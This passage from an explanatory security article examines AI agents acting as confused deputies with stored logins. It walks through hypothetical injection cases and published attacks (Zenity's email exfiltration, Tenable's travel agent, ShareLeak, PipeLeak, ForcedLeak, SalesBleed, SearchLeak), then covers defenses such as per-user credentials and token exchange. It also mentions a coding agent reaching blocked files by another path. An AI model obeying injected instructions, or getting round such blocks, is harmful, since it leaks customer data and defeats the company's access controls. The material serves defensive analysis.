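This meets Siu and colleagues' condition, although Sam did nothing wrong. It is not a prompt injection, because in their fuller account of direct injection the user explicitly asks the agent to put the user's commands above its instructions, and Sam only asked a question. A model that resisted every injection could still give him the answer.

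In the second case, Sam plans to join a competitor and wants to take a customer list with him. Dana has instructed the agent to show representatives only their own accounts. Sam types that this rule does not apply today because he is covering the whole region, and asks for every contract that ends this quarter. If the model accepts this, the agent returns records from far beyond his 150. The injection overcomes Dana's instruction, but Sam gets those records only because the agent uses Dana's login. If the agent used Sam's login, the same message would return only records he could already read.

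In the third case, Sam asks the agent to summarize new mail in the shared inbox. Mallory has sent a message telling the agent to find every customer whose contract ends this quarter and email the list to an outside address. If the agent has a tool for sending email and the model obeys, Mallory receives records that the agent read with Dana's login.

Siu and colleagues' condition compares the agent's permissions with those of the signed-in user, Sam, so the agent meets it for records outside Sam's 150 but not for those inside. This is odd, because Mallory isn't allowed to read any of them. Gallo's definition fits better. It requires that a party without a privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and that the deputy uses the privilege as a consequence. If an email counts as a request, the definition applies to Mallory for every record on the list.

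In the fourth case, Mallory sends the same email, but the agent runs on end-user credentials, in this case Sam's own login. It finds which of his 150 contracts end this quarter and emails them to Mallory. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on real products through a user's own login.

Sam has permission for every record the agent read, so the agent is not a confused deputy by Siu and colleagues' condition. They would still count the case as a security breach because it is an indirect injection. It also violates what they call data isolation, the requirement that information flow only where permissions allow.

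| Case | Login used | Prompt injection | Agent can read more than Sam | Condition of Siu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam asks innocently for record 9120 | Dana's | No | Yes | Met |
| Sam injects | Dana's | Direct | Yes | Met |
| Mallory injects by email | Dana's | Indirect | Yes | Met for records outside Sam's 150 |
| Mallory injects by email | Sam's | Indirect | No | Not met |

Prompt injection and excess authority can therefore occur separately. When Sam makes an innocent request, the agent has excess authority but nobody has injected anything. If Mallory's email injects instructions into an agent running on Sam's login, the agent still has no more authority than its user.

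The two faults also need different fixes. A model that ignored every injection would stop Mallory in both cases and Sam when he tried deliberately, but it could still answer Sam's innocent question about Northgate Dairy. Running the agent on Sam's login would keep him within his 150 records whatever he typed, but Mallory could still try to get those 150.

### Two uses of the term

Many writers do call the last case a confused deputy. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to an agent induced to use authority derived from its user on behalf of another party. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the idea: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani and colleagues likewise describe injected content as borrowing the user's authority. Under this broader usage, the agent is a confused deputy because it has more access than Mallory, even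 though it has no more than Sam.

The broader usage is older than AI agents. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay on web security, applies the term to the web browser. When a user signs in to a webmail service, the browser stores a cookie, a small file that proves the user has signed in, and automatically attaches it to every request it sends to the service. A malicious page in another tab can therefore make the browser send a request that appears to come from the user, such as one to delete all their email. The browser has only the user's authority, just as the agent has only Sam's in the last case. The essay calls this *ambient authority* because the browser adds it to every request without anyone specifying it.

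*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "confused deputy" for injection through web content, but points out that an injection makes it unclear what the deputy's own user wanted, whereas in the traditional problem it is unclear which party the deputy is serving. The agent running on Sam's login has only Sam's permissions, and it mistakes Mallory's instruction for part of the task Sam gave it.

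David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because developers can only reduce the risk from a model, whereas they can fix a traditional confused deputy, as Hardy did with capabilities. The article recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of any party whose text it reads, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, an agent that opened Mallory's email would have no access to customer records.

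Buckley and Schroeder de Witt turn a similar idea into a formal condition, which they call privilege escalation rather than a confused deputy. An action *a* escalates privilege if

there is a party u in I(a) such that u has no permission for a

where I(a) is the set of everyone whose information influenced the action. Their basic version defines permissions for whole operations, so applying it to Dana's agent means treating "read record 9120" as an operation of its own. All four cases then meet the condition. Sam lacks permission in the first two, and Mallory lacks it in the others, whichever login the agent uses.

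Harmless requests also meet this condition. Suppose someone at Harbour Foods emails the shared inbox to ask when their contract ends, and Sam asks the agent to draft a reply. The email influences the agent's decision to open record 4711, and the sender has no permission to use the company's database. The lookup therefore counts as a privilege escalation that the system should block, even though Sam is allowed to read the record and wants to answer the customer. Siu and colleagues would allow the lookup because it serves Sam's task. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept that their rule can block legitimate work, and suggest that an agent could sometimes avoid this by acting before it reads the other party's text. But this agent has to read the email to know what the customer wants.

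Most of the disagreement over the term disappears once we specify whose authority we are comparing with the agent's. An agent that runs on Sam's login is not a confused deputy with respect to Sam, because he could already do anything it can do for him. It can still be one with respect to Mallory, who doesn't have Sam's access. If the agent runs on Dana's login instead, it can be a confused deputy with respect to both Sam and Mallory, because it can use access that neither of them has.

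## What attacks on such agents have shown

Security researchers have attacked agents both from Sam's position, typing to the agent as one of its users, and from Mallory's, where they could only send it an email or fill in a form. Most of this evidence comes from staged tests by firms that sell defenses against such attacks. The testers choose the settings, and two of the firms, Zenity and Tenable, also built the agents they attacked. Such tests can show that an attack works on one set-up, but not how many companies run a similar agent or how often anyone attacks one.

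### An email to a customer-service agent

In early 2025, Zenity, the company Bargury co-founded, took Mallory's position and attacked a simplified replica of a customer-service agent, not the agent itself. The consultancy McKinsey had built the original in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft had presented it on YouTube as a leading example of the product. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the attack.

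The replica started whenever anyone emailed it. It was meant to look up any details missing from a customer's request, then forward the request to the right representative. It had a knowledge file of account owners, a tool for retrieving Salesforce records and the ability to send email. McKinsey's original used several customer databases instead of Salesforce.

The attack had three stages:

1. The researchers got the agent to email them the names of its knowledge files and tools.
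2. They sent an email asking for the contents of the account-owner file by name. The agent replied with the whole file, which had about ten rows. Zenity estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time.
3. They sent another email that named the Salesforce tool and told the agent to retrieve customer records with it. The agent sent back dozens of full records, as many as fitted into one email.

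No employee clicked on or approved anything. Zenity overstates the result by calling it the theft of an entire customer database. The attack extracted dozens of records from a replica, although an attacker could presumably have sent more emails to get the rest. Office 365 for IT Pros is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but still found this one "sobering reading" (*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, 2025).

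Zenity reported the attack to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behavior on March 13 and issued a fix on April 24. It rated the problem critical and paid an $8,000 bounty. After the fix, the researchers' emails stopped working. Microsoft did not explain what it had changed, but Zenity Labs concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that tries to recognize injections and block them before they reach the agent. Zenity argues that different wording or another language would get past it. That is plausible, since unfamiliar injections worked far better than familiar ones in Ye and colleagues' tests, but Zenity gives no example of a reworded email that succeeded after the fix.

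Zenity also doesn't say whether the Salesforce tool used the login of the researcher who built the replica or a separate account. The login was almost certainly a stored one, because an incoming email started the agent and nobody was there to sign in. The account-owner file was part of the agent's own knowledge, so the agent may have leaked it without using the Salesforce login.

Zenity blames part of the problem on McKinsey's decision to let any email start the agent, and advises makers to list the addresses that are allowed to. This would work for an agent that deals with a few known suppliers, but it is less useful for one that has to answer the public.

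### A customer who asks for other people's bookings

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test from the user's side of the chat. The security company built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, gave it restrictive instructions, and connected it to a SharePoint file of invented customers and card numbers. The agent could create, retrieve and update reservations, and it had a knowledge base with the prices of extras such as a spa day.

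Those instructions had some effect. When a researcher asked the agent what tools it had, it refused to say. The researcher then rephrased the request as a set of instructions for the agent, a known type of injection, and received the full list.

A researcher got the card numbers without using any trick. Tenable had given the agent a tool that retrieves a single reservation, so that customers could see only one at a time. When the researcher asked for reservations 23 to 25, the model called the tool three times and put the card details from all three bookings into one answer.

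The tool limited how many records each call could return, but nothing checked whether a reservation belonged to the person asking. A customer who asked only for reservation 24 would presumably have received it too, even if someone else had booked it. This resembles Sam's innocent question about Northgate Dairy.

Tenable intended the update tool for changes such as new travel dates or an extra guest, but the tool could also write to the price field. A researcher used an injection to make the agent change a price from $1,000 to $0. An attack like this can cost the company money without stealing any data.

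Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* adds that the attack could bypass identity checks. Any checks the travel agent had were probably written into its instructions, since none of the tools Tenable lists verifies a customer's identity.

Tenable doesn't state whose login the agent used for SharePoint. A travel company's customers would not normally have accounts on its SharePoint site, so in real use an agent like this would need a stored login. In the test, though, one researcher may have played both maker and customer from a single account. The inference that the agent used its maker's login is therefore weaker than for Zenity's replica.

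Tenable mentions no response from Microsoft, and it isn't obvious what Microsoft could have patched, because the tools did what their settings allowed. Tenable advises companies that use agents to find out which data each agent can reach, split up sensitive data stores and limit updates to specific fields. The post ends by promoting Tenable's own product for securing AI.

### Instructions hidden in web forms

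On April 15, 2026, the start-up Capsule Security disclosed two attacks in which an outsider only had to fill in a form. It named the attack on Copilot Studio ShareLeak and the one on Salesforce's Agentforce PipeLeak. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes both. diyhaven858's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), a repost of a VentureBeat article, adds dates and interviews.

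In ShareLeak, the attacker entered text in the comment field of a public SharePoint form that imitated a system message, which carries an agent's standing instructions. Copilot Studio joined this text to the agent's real instructions without sanitizing it. The agent then looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in connected SharePoint lists and emailed them to the attacker through Outlook. Ye and colleagues' test of role tags helps explain why such an imitation could work.

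Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 15, 2026. A week later it appeared in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21520, a number Microsoft assigned, according to MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10 and reports that an attacker does not need to sign in. Capsule called it "highly unusual" for Microsoft to give a catalog number to a prompt injection in a platform for building agents.

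Capsule most likely got the data out before the ShareLeak patch existed. VentureBeat places the leak in Capsule's own testing, and neither it nor CSO Online describes a test after January 15. IT Brief UK cites Capsule itself as saying that ShareLeak has been patched, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists an official fix. However, Claw Times states that the patch did not fully prevent the data from leaking, and VentureBeat's headline can be read the same way.

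PipeLeak began with instructions hidden in a sales lead, submitted through a public website form where prospective customers leave their details. The agent followed the instructions only when an employee asked it to review the lead. It then retrieved other leads with a function called GetLeadsInformation and emailed them out, and the employee saw no sign of this. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the testers never reached a limit on how much the agent would send.

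According to CSO Online, Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the exfiltration route "configuration-specific", because customers could already choose to require human approval for the agent's actions. Claw Times reports that Salesforce later made this approval the default for email actions and said it had fixed the scenario Capsule described.

Neither CSO Online nor VentureBeat identifies the login that either agent used. The ShareLeak agent probably used a stored login, since VentureBeat describes the agents at risk as ones triggered by form submissions, and STAR Labs lists the attack as needing no action from any user. PipeLeak is harder to judge because an employee was present, so the agent could have used that employee's permissions, the maker's, or those of a separate account.

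### One kind of form, three ways out

PipeLeak was the second of three published attacks that entered Agentforce through a lead form. The first was ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. When an employee asked Agentforce to process a lead, the agent also carried out instructions hidden in the lead's description field. According to The Hacker News (2025), the agent sent data to a web domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses. The domain's registration had expired, so anyone could buy it for as little as $5.

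Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing its list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. This closed the web-address route that Noma had used. PipeLeak still worked because its agent emailed the records with a tool it was allowed to use.

Zenity reported the third attack, SalesBleed, to Salesforce in June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, writes that the hidden instructions made the agent look up company names and deal sizes and leak them through DNS, the system computers use to find a website's numerical address. An attacker can put stolen data into the name of a site they control and read it when a computer looks up that name, even if no page loads. This method bypassed the filter Salesforce used to remove untrusted links from the agent's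 answers. Salesforce fixed the bypass on August 18.

Zenity calls SalesBleed a "zero-click" attack, but according to *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), the instructions remained in Salesforce until an employee asked the agent to process the record. Sales teams do this routinely, so the attacker would not have had to persuade anyone to do anything unusual.

All three attacks got in the same way, and the reported fixes for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed addressed how data left. This helps, because an outsider gains nothing from records that stay inside the company. But after each fix the agent could still read the same records, so the next attacker only had to find another way to get them out. Zenity points out that its hidden instructions could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts.

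### What the stored login contributed

Paz told VentureBeat that an agent becomes exploitable when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. ShareLeak and PipeLeak fit this description, but it applies equally whether the agent reads private data with its user's login or its maker's. Other cases help to separate the effect of the login from the effects of the injection and the agent's ability to send data out.

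In December 2023, Bargury presented HackerBot on the blog mbgsec (2023). This Copilot Studio bot was connected to a SharePoint site for "HR Compliance" with a "High Restricted" label. Anyone who opened the bot's web address could list and download the site's files without signing in. Visitors had no SharePoint permissions, so the bot must have used stored access. It delivered the files in the chat, so it didn't need an email tool. Bargury describes a feature of the bot that anyone could use without tricking the model. Copilot Studio has changed a great deal since 2023, but the demonstration shows that stored access and an open chat can be enough to expose restricted data.

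Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, works with the permissions of the person using it rather than those of a maker, so an attacker can't use a maker's login. Researchers have still made it leak data. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes SearchLeak, an attack in which a victim clicks a specially made link on a Microsoft domain and the attacker could then obtain the victim's emails and files, including one-time sign-in codes. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (December 3, 2026) reports three attacks on the same assistant that begin with an email and need no click.

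| Demonstration | Who supplied the text | Login that read the data | Injection | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerBot | Anyone with the link | Stored (inferred) | Not needed | In the chat |
| Zenity's replica, Salesforce records | Outsider, by email | Stored (inferred) | Indirect | By email |
| Tenable's travel agent, card details | User | Probably stored (inferred) | Not needed | In the chat |
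| ShareLeak | Outsider, through a form | Probably stored (inferred) | Indirect | By email |
| PipeLeak | Outsider, through a form | Unknown | Indirect | By email |
| SearchLeak | Outsider, through a link | The victim's own | Indirect | To the attacker, after a click |

Whose credentials the agent uses matters most when the attacker is a user. If the travel agent had read SharePoint with each customer's own permissions, SharePoint would not have returned other people's reservations, however the customer phrased the question. Removing an email tool would not have helped, because the agent sent its answers directly to the customer.

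An outside attacker depends more on the injection and a way to get data out than on the stored login. Without the injection, Zenity's agent would have forwarded the email like any other. If the agent had been unable to send records to a stranger, it could still have retrieved them, but the attacker would not have received them. The stored login let the agent read Salesforce when nobody had signed in, and the login's permissions determined which records the agent could send. PipeLeak may not have needed a stored login, since the employee's own permissions could have been enough.

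### What instructions and filters caught

Instructions and filters did better in the tests than some headlines suggest. Tenable's instructions stopped a plain question about the agent's tools, and Microsoft's fix stopped the emails that Zenity had used, so anyone copying the published attack would have failed. But Tenable got around its own instructions with only a small change of wording, and it got the card details without rewording anything.

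VentureBeat reports that during Capsule's tests of ShareLeak, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data was still sent out. It doesn't explain why the warning didn't stop the email tool. A company that measures only how many attacks its filter recognizes would miss this failure.

A second safeguard, data-loss prevention, is supposed to stop confidential information from leaving a company. It did not react because the agent sent the email through an ordinary Outlook action that the system treated as authorized. The maker had presumably added that action so the agent could write to people.

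Attackers can also spread an injection over several messages. Capsule describes attacks in which each message looks harmless and only the whole sequence reveals the purpose, so a filter that examines messages one at a time would not flag them. In another of Capsule's tests, a rule blocked a coding agent from certain files, and the agent found a different path to the same data. Capsule did not name the product, so outsiders cannot check that result.

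Vendors disagree about what to do instead. Capsule sells small language models that check each tool call before it runs. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that analyzing an agent's intent will sometimes work but cannot always work. He prefers to track what agents do, and CrowdStrike sells software for that, so both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Zaitsev is still right that analyzing intent cannot always work, because a second model that reads the attacker's text can also make mistakes.

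Filters are still useful because they slow attackers down and catch people who reuse old tricks. Dana should also keep her instruction about sales representatives and their own accounts, since it will prevent many improper answers. But even with both in place, her login can still reach all 40,000 records, so a message that gets past them can expose as much as before.

### Demonstrations and real thefts

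The published accounts of the Zenity, Tenable and Capsule tests name no company that lost data. One public database lists Capsule's findings as an incident, in an entry titled *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (OECD, 2026), which states that the vulnerabilities "were exploited in practice (not just theoretical)". But an AI system wrote the entry, which identifies no victim and appears to treat Capsule's demonstrations as thefts. STAR Labs reports Microsoft's status for ShareLeak as "Not Exploited". VentureBeat's advice that companies check their logs for the weeks before the patch is a precaution, not evidence of a break-in.

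Capsule also had a reason to make its findings sound alarming. It disclosed them on the same day it launched publicly and announced $7 million in funding, according to its press release (Capsule Security, 2026). Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* lists ShareLeak and PipeLeak as "proof points" for the new company.

A sales motive doesn't make a test's results false, and the companies whose products failed have confirmed much of this evidence. Microsoft reproduced Zenity's result and paid Zenity for the finding, then confirmed ShareLeak and patched it. Salesforce acknowledged the injection in PipeLeak but disputed how much of the problem was its fault. Tenable's test has no such confirmation, but it is simple enough for anyone with Copilot Studio to repeat. There is therefore good evidence that these attacks can work, but almost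 none about how often they happen.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice a theft. The employee in Capsule's PipeLeak test received no warning. If Mallory attacked Dana's agent the same way, the database log would show only Dana's name, and the email would leave through an account the company allowed the agent to use.

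## Having each user sign in with their own account

Dana can stop sharing her access by switching each of her agent's tools from maker-provided to end-user credentials. The agent then queries the customer database with the login of whoever is asking, so Sam can use it to read only the 150 records he already has access to, instead of 40,000.

### How the database comes to refuse

Suppose Sam asks the agent to open record 9120, the Northgate Dairy record that his own account can't read:

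1. The model produces the tool call "get record 9120".
2. The platform looks for a database connection that belongs to Sam. If it finds none, and Sam has no session elsewhere that Microsoft's platform can reuse, the agent shows him a sign-in link.
3. Sam signs in with his own database account, and the authorization server issues a token for that account.
4. Sam returns to the chat and retries his request. The platform sends the tool call with his token.
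5. The database checks what Sam's account may read and refuses the request.
6. The platform passes the error to the model, which tells Sam that it couldn't open the record.

The model has no part in the refusal. Sam could convince the model that he covers the whole region and still get nothing, because the database receives only his token and a record number.

This solves the problem in the two cases where Sam makes the request, whether innocently or with an injection. He can still have the agent list his own 150 customers before he leaves for a competitor, but he could copy that list from the database himself.

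The setting only helps if the service checks each user's permissions, and some services don't. Gomez built three agents for a conference demonstration, covering sales, finance and inventory. They shared one MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Copilot Studio restricted each agent to its own few tools, even if the model tried to call others. But Gomez found no matching check in the server's code. It used no key, token or identity, so the server would give the same answer whoever had signed in.

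*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) reports that large companies have the same problem. It describes a system that connects a company's workforce to dozens of MCP servers. Before the company centralized sign-in, some teams had left out authentication because their servers were "internal only", and others had used one fixed key for every caller.

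End-user credentials also do nothing for information stored in the agent itself, such as the account-owner file that Zenity's researchers extracted.

### Passing the user's identity along

An agent that uses a calendar, a document store and a customer database might have to ask Sam to sign in three times. *Token exchange* can avoid this. A service in the middle, such as the agent platform, exchanges the token it received when Sam signed in for one that works at the next service and still identifies him. The new token is often called an *on-behalf-of token*.

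The middle service could instead sign in as itself, but Auth0's *On-Behalf-Of Token Exchange* explains that the next service could then identify only the calling application. It could not apply Sam's permissions.

The general standard for token exchange comes from Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*. If Dana's company used it, a lookup would work like this:

1. Sam signs in to the chat, and the platform receives a token that names him.
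2. The model produces a tool call for the customer database.
3. The platform sends Sam's token to the authorization server, along with proof of its own identity and the name of the service it wants to call.
4. The server checks the request against the company's policy and issues a new token for the database.
5. The platform attaches the new token to the tool call, and the database applies Sam's permissions.

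The new token can carry fewer permissions than the first and can expire quickly. The one in the standard's example lasts a minute.

Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, follows similar steps but uses its own variant. Tyk, which makes software for managing connections between programs, warns that Entra rejects requests written to the RFC 8693 standard. Microsoft attaches roles only to the user, not to the application acting for them, so a powerful application can't raise Sam's permissions. An application also can't redeem a token meant for a different application, which limits what a thief could do with a token stolen elsewhere. The exchange works only for user accounts, so a user must sign in first.

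Jones and colleagues distinguish two kinds of exchanged token. With *impersonation*, the token identifies only Sam, and the database can't tell the agent from Sam at his desk. With *delegation*, it identifies both of them. The relevant part of a delegation token for Sam's lookup might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "sam",
  "act": { "sub": "account-lookup-agent" }
}
```

The first field gives the subject, whose permissions apply. The "act" field gives the actor, which is the program making the request.

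The second name matters when something goes wrong. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, warns that services often log an agent's requests as if the user had made them. With impersonation tokens, the 51 Monday-morning lookups would at least appear under 51 employees' names instead of Dana's. But if one of Mallory's emails caused Sam's lookup, the log would suggest that Sam had run it himself.

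A delegation token lets the database record that the agent made the request in Sam's name. Mallory's name still wouldn't appear in the log, but an investigator would know to check what the agent had been reading. Kumar and colleagues also report that when a security review needed to know what every agent had done for every user in the previous month, they could find out with one query of their central log.

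Without on-behalf-of tokens, developers tend to let the agent replay the user's own token or give it a broad fixed key. According to *AI Identity* (2026), both destroy the accountability that made OAuth valuable. On-behalf-of tokens aren't fully standardized, though. McGuinness notes in the April 2026 draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the actor across token types. A company that buys from several vendors may therefore find the agent's name in different places, or not at all.

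*Delegation Without Trust* compares several identity standards and finds that token exchange records who delegated authority to whom, but only partly narrows that authority. If the new token carries all of Sam's permissions, an agent under Mallory's influence can use all of them.

Canceling access can also take time. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the two tokens, so canceling Sam's first token doesn't necessarily cancel the second. The sample token in Microsoft's instructions lasts about 54 minutes.

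### Microsoft's control over maker credentials

A maker who can choose end-user credentials can also switch back to maker-provided ones. Microsoft allows both kinds by default, but administrators can block maker-provided credentials for an *environment* (a separate workspace that holds a set of agents and their connections) or for a group of environments.

Blocking maker credentials also affects agents already in use. After the change takes effect, which may take about a minute, every tool of every existing agent in the environment requires end-user credentials, and users have to sign in to the connected services when they start a new conversation. The control also covers the automated flows that agents start and stored secrets such as API keys. If an administrator sets it for a group of environments, none of them can opt out.

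At Dana's company, up to 600 people could suddenly see a sign-in prompt. Any of them without a database account would be unable to use the lookup agent, and agents that run without a user present would fail. Microsoft advises administrators to prepare makers and users before the change. Administrators could also list the agents that depend on maker credentials and test the block in a small environment first.

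Microsoft has repeatedly postponed the control's full release. Its first notice, republished by itelio, announced a preview for early August 2025 and general availability for that fall. Microsoft's release plan dates the preview to September 3. Microsoft then announced general availability for September 19 and later for October 30, before settling on August 25, 2026. A Microsoft roadmap entry published in July 2026 still listed the control as "in development".

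These are all planned dates for general availability, so Microsoft may not have met the last one. However, its current instructions include steps for turning the control on and don't describe it as a preview, so it appears to be usable now. It protects only companies whose administrators have turned it on. An administrator can check whether it is available by looking for "Control maker credential options" in the Power Platform admin center. Microsoft planned to release the related control, which detects agents that share credentials unsafely, in September 2026.

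### Repeated sign-ins

Microsoft says agents ask users to sign in again whenever a token expires or the service revokes it. A company's security policy can also interrupt a token exchange, for example by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The platform then has to send Sam back to sign in before the agent can continue.

In a guide to single sign-on for custom connectors, Microsoft describes agents that work for their maker but fail for the next user. This happens because the platform completes some of the connection steps in the background while the maker adds the tool. If Dana tests her agent alone, she won't find the fault until Sam complains. She might then switch back to maker-provided credentials, as the It Ain't Boring blogger did.

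A company can remove much of this friction. In the system Kumar and colleagues describe, employees sign in once through a gateway between their AI tools and the company's services. The gateway stores each person's token, gives the AI tool a reference to the session instead of the token, and renews expired tokens without asking the user again. But somebody has to build and maintain the gateway, and Kumar and colleagues found it harder to get every team to use it than to make the cryptography work.

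Users can also develop what South calls "consent fatigue," approving permission requests by reflex because they face too many. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) demonstrated an attack that used a fake sign-in request. A malicious Copilot Studio agent, hosted on a genuine Microsoft address, got a user to approve the attacker's app and then sent the resulting token to the attacker.

### SearchLeak and the user's own rights

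Even when each user signs in with their own account, Mallory can still try to make the agent misuse Sam's access. For example, SearchLeak, the attack that began when a victim clicked a link, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which already worked with each user's own permissions.

Researchers at the data-security company Varonis found the attack. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, explains how it combined three weaknesses:

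- **The link carried instructions.** Copilot's search page accepted text from a web link and treated it as a request to carry out. The victim didn't have to type anything.
- **A filter acted too late.** The instructions made Copilot find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Copilot would have made the image harmless once its answer was complete, but the victim's browser started loading it while Copilot was still writing.
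- **A trusted service passed on the data.** Microsoft's page blocked images from unknown websites but allowed them from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing then requested the image from the attacker's server, and that request contained the subject line.

Even a subject line can be sensitive, since emails with one-time sign-in codes sometimes put the code there. Taler writes that attackers could also have obtained meeting details and private files from SharePoint and OneDrive. The attack text in the post steals only a subject line, so it is weaker evidence that they could have stolen whole files. Still, the victim's permissions would not have prevented that, because Copilot could read anything the victim could.

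In this attack, Copilot read the email through the victim's account, and the victim had the right to read it, so no permission check failed. Stricter sign-in would not have stopped the attack, because the victim was the person signed in.

Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on June 4, according to The Next Web, and Varonis disclosed it on June 15. By then Microsoft had fixed it, and customers didn't need to install anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports severity scores of 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The fix stopped this attack but didn't change whose permissions Copilot uses.

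If Dana's company uses end-user credentials, Mallory's email exploits Sam's login (the fourth of the four cases) instead of Dana's (the third). The attack still works, but Mallory can obtain at most 150 customer records through Sam instead of 40,000.

How much this limits an attack depends on who is using the agent when it opens the email. If Dana asks for a summary of the shared inbox, the agent runs with her login and can again reach all 40,000 records. Mallory doesn't need to know who Dana is, and can keep sending emails until someone with broad access asks the agent to read one.

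Many employees also have more access than their jobs require. Sam might have kept his permissions from an old regional project, or a colleague might have shared a folder with the whole company by mistake. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* points out that files exposed in these ways often went unnoticed until someone searched for them. An AI assistant can search them in seconds, for its user or for an attacker who has injected instructions. Removing old permissions is tedious, but it reduces what the user or an attacker can get.

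SearchLeak only read data, but the possible damage is growing as assistants gain the ability to change it. According to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data*, Microsoft's release notes for December 1, 2026 list new write, update and delete actions for some of the connectors that link Microsoft 365 Copilot to other companies' systems. An injected instruction that triggered such an action could alter a customer's record as well as leak it.

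### When the user has no account

Individual sign-in works only if everyone who uses the agent has an account in the system it accesses. Sam has one, but a travel company's customers or an analyst without a Salesforce licence would not. The company can create accounts for these people, which may be expensive, or leave them without access.

Kumar and colleagues describe a compromise for employees. The user signs in to the gateway, which checks whether that person may use a particular service account. If so, the gateway attaches the service account's credential to the request and records both identities in the log. They warn that without the permission check, the arrangement would create a confused deputy.

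The check still doesn't limit which individual records a user can reach. The gateway checks whether Sam may use the service account, but the database then applies the account's permissions, not Sam's. If that account can read 5,000 customer records, Sam can request any of them. This is fine for data that every approved user may see, such as a product catalog, but it would bring back the problem with record 9120.

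In a group chat, several people can read an answer that the agent obtained with one person's login. If Dana asks about Northgate Dairy in a sales channel, the agent can correctly use her permissions and still show the record to Sam, even if he isn't allowed to see it. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output, but notes that no popular protocol supports agents shared by users with different permissions. Until one does, Dana can avoid the problem by having the agent answer questions about customer records only in private chats.

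## Agents that run with no user present

End-user credentials work only when a user is there to sign in. Suppose Dana builds a second agent to answer customers overnight. It starts whenever an email reaches the shared inbox, looks up the sender's support ticket in the customer database and replies with the ticket's status. This is an *autonomous agent*, meaning an event or a schedule starts it and no signed-in user is present.

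When an email arrives at 2 a.m., the platform has nobody to show a sign-in link to. The customer who wrote the email has no account in the database. Token exchange can't help, because it starts with a signed-in user's token. The platform could save Sam's login in the afternoon and use it at night, but that would turn the login into an embedded identity, and the agent would use it for Mallory's emails too.

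An administrator who blocks maker-provided credentials also stops agents like this one. Microsoft warns that with the block on, "All agent triggers must involve an active user." A company that wants overnight agents has to keep them in an environment where the block is off, but it can still turn the block on in the environments where employees chat with shared agents.

### Whose login the agent can use

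"Maker-provided" means that the maker sets up the login, but the account need not be the maker's own. When Dana creates the connection, she can sign in as herself or with a service account that an administrator has made for the agent. A newer option is an identity that the company issues to the agent itself.

| Login | What it can reach | Who is responsible for it | Name in the logs | When Dana leaves |
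|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's own | Whatever Dana can, through the agent's tools | Dana | Dana | The agent may stop, or keep running on her access |
| Service account | What an administrator grants | Whoever the company names | The service account | The agent keeps running, but the company should change any password she knew |
| Agent's own identity | What an administrator grants, within the platform's limits | The company, through a named employee | The agent's account | The agent keeps running, but may need a new person in charge |

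OWASP recommends dedicated accounts for low-code apps, and the same reasoning applies to agents that run with no user present. However, *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a guide for makers, recommends always using maker credentials for autonomous agents, provided that the maker treats them like a service account. That means giving the login as few privileges as possible, monitoring its use and regularly replacing its secrets.

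Dana can't follow this advice with her own account. If she gave up her access to most customer records, she couldn't do her job, and the logs would still mix her queries with the agent's. The advice makes sense if she enters the login for a separate account, in which case it is essentially the same as OWASP's.

A service account also has drawbacks. Dana has to wait for an administrator to create it, and that kind of delay is what made embedded logins attractive. The company may also have to pay for another licence. And if a busy administrator copies Dana's permissions to the new account to get the agent working, the log will be clearer but the agent will still be able to reach all 40,000 records.

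### Accounts that belong to the agent

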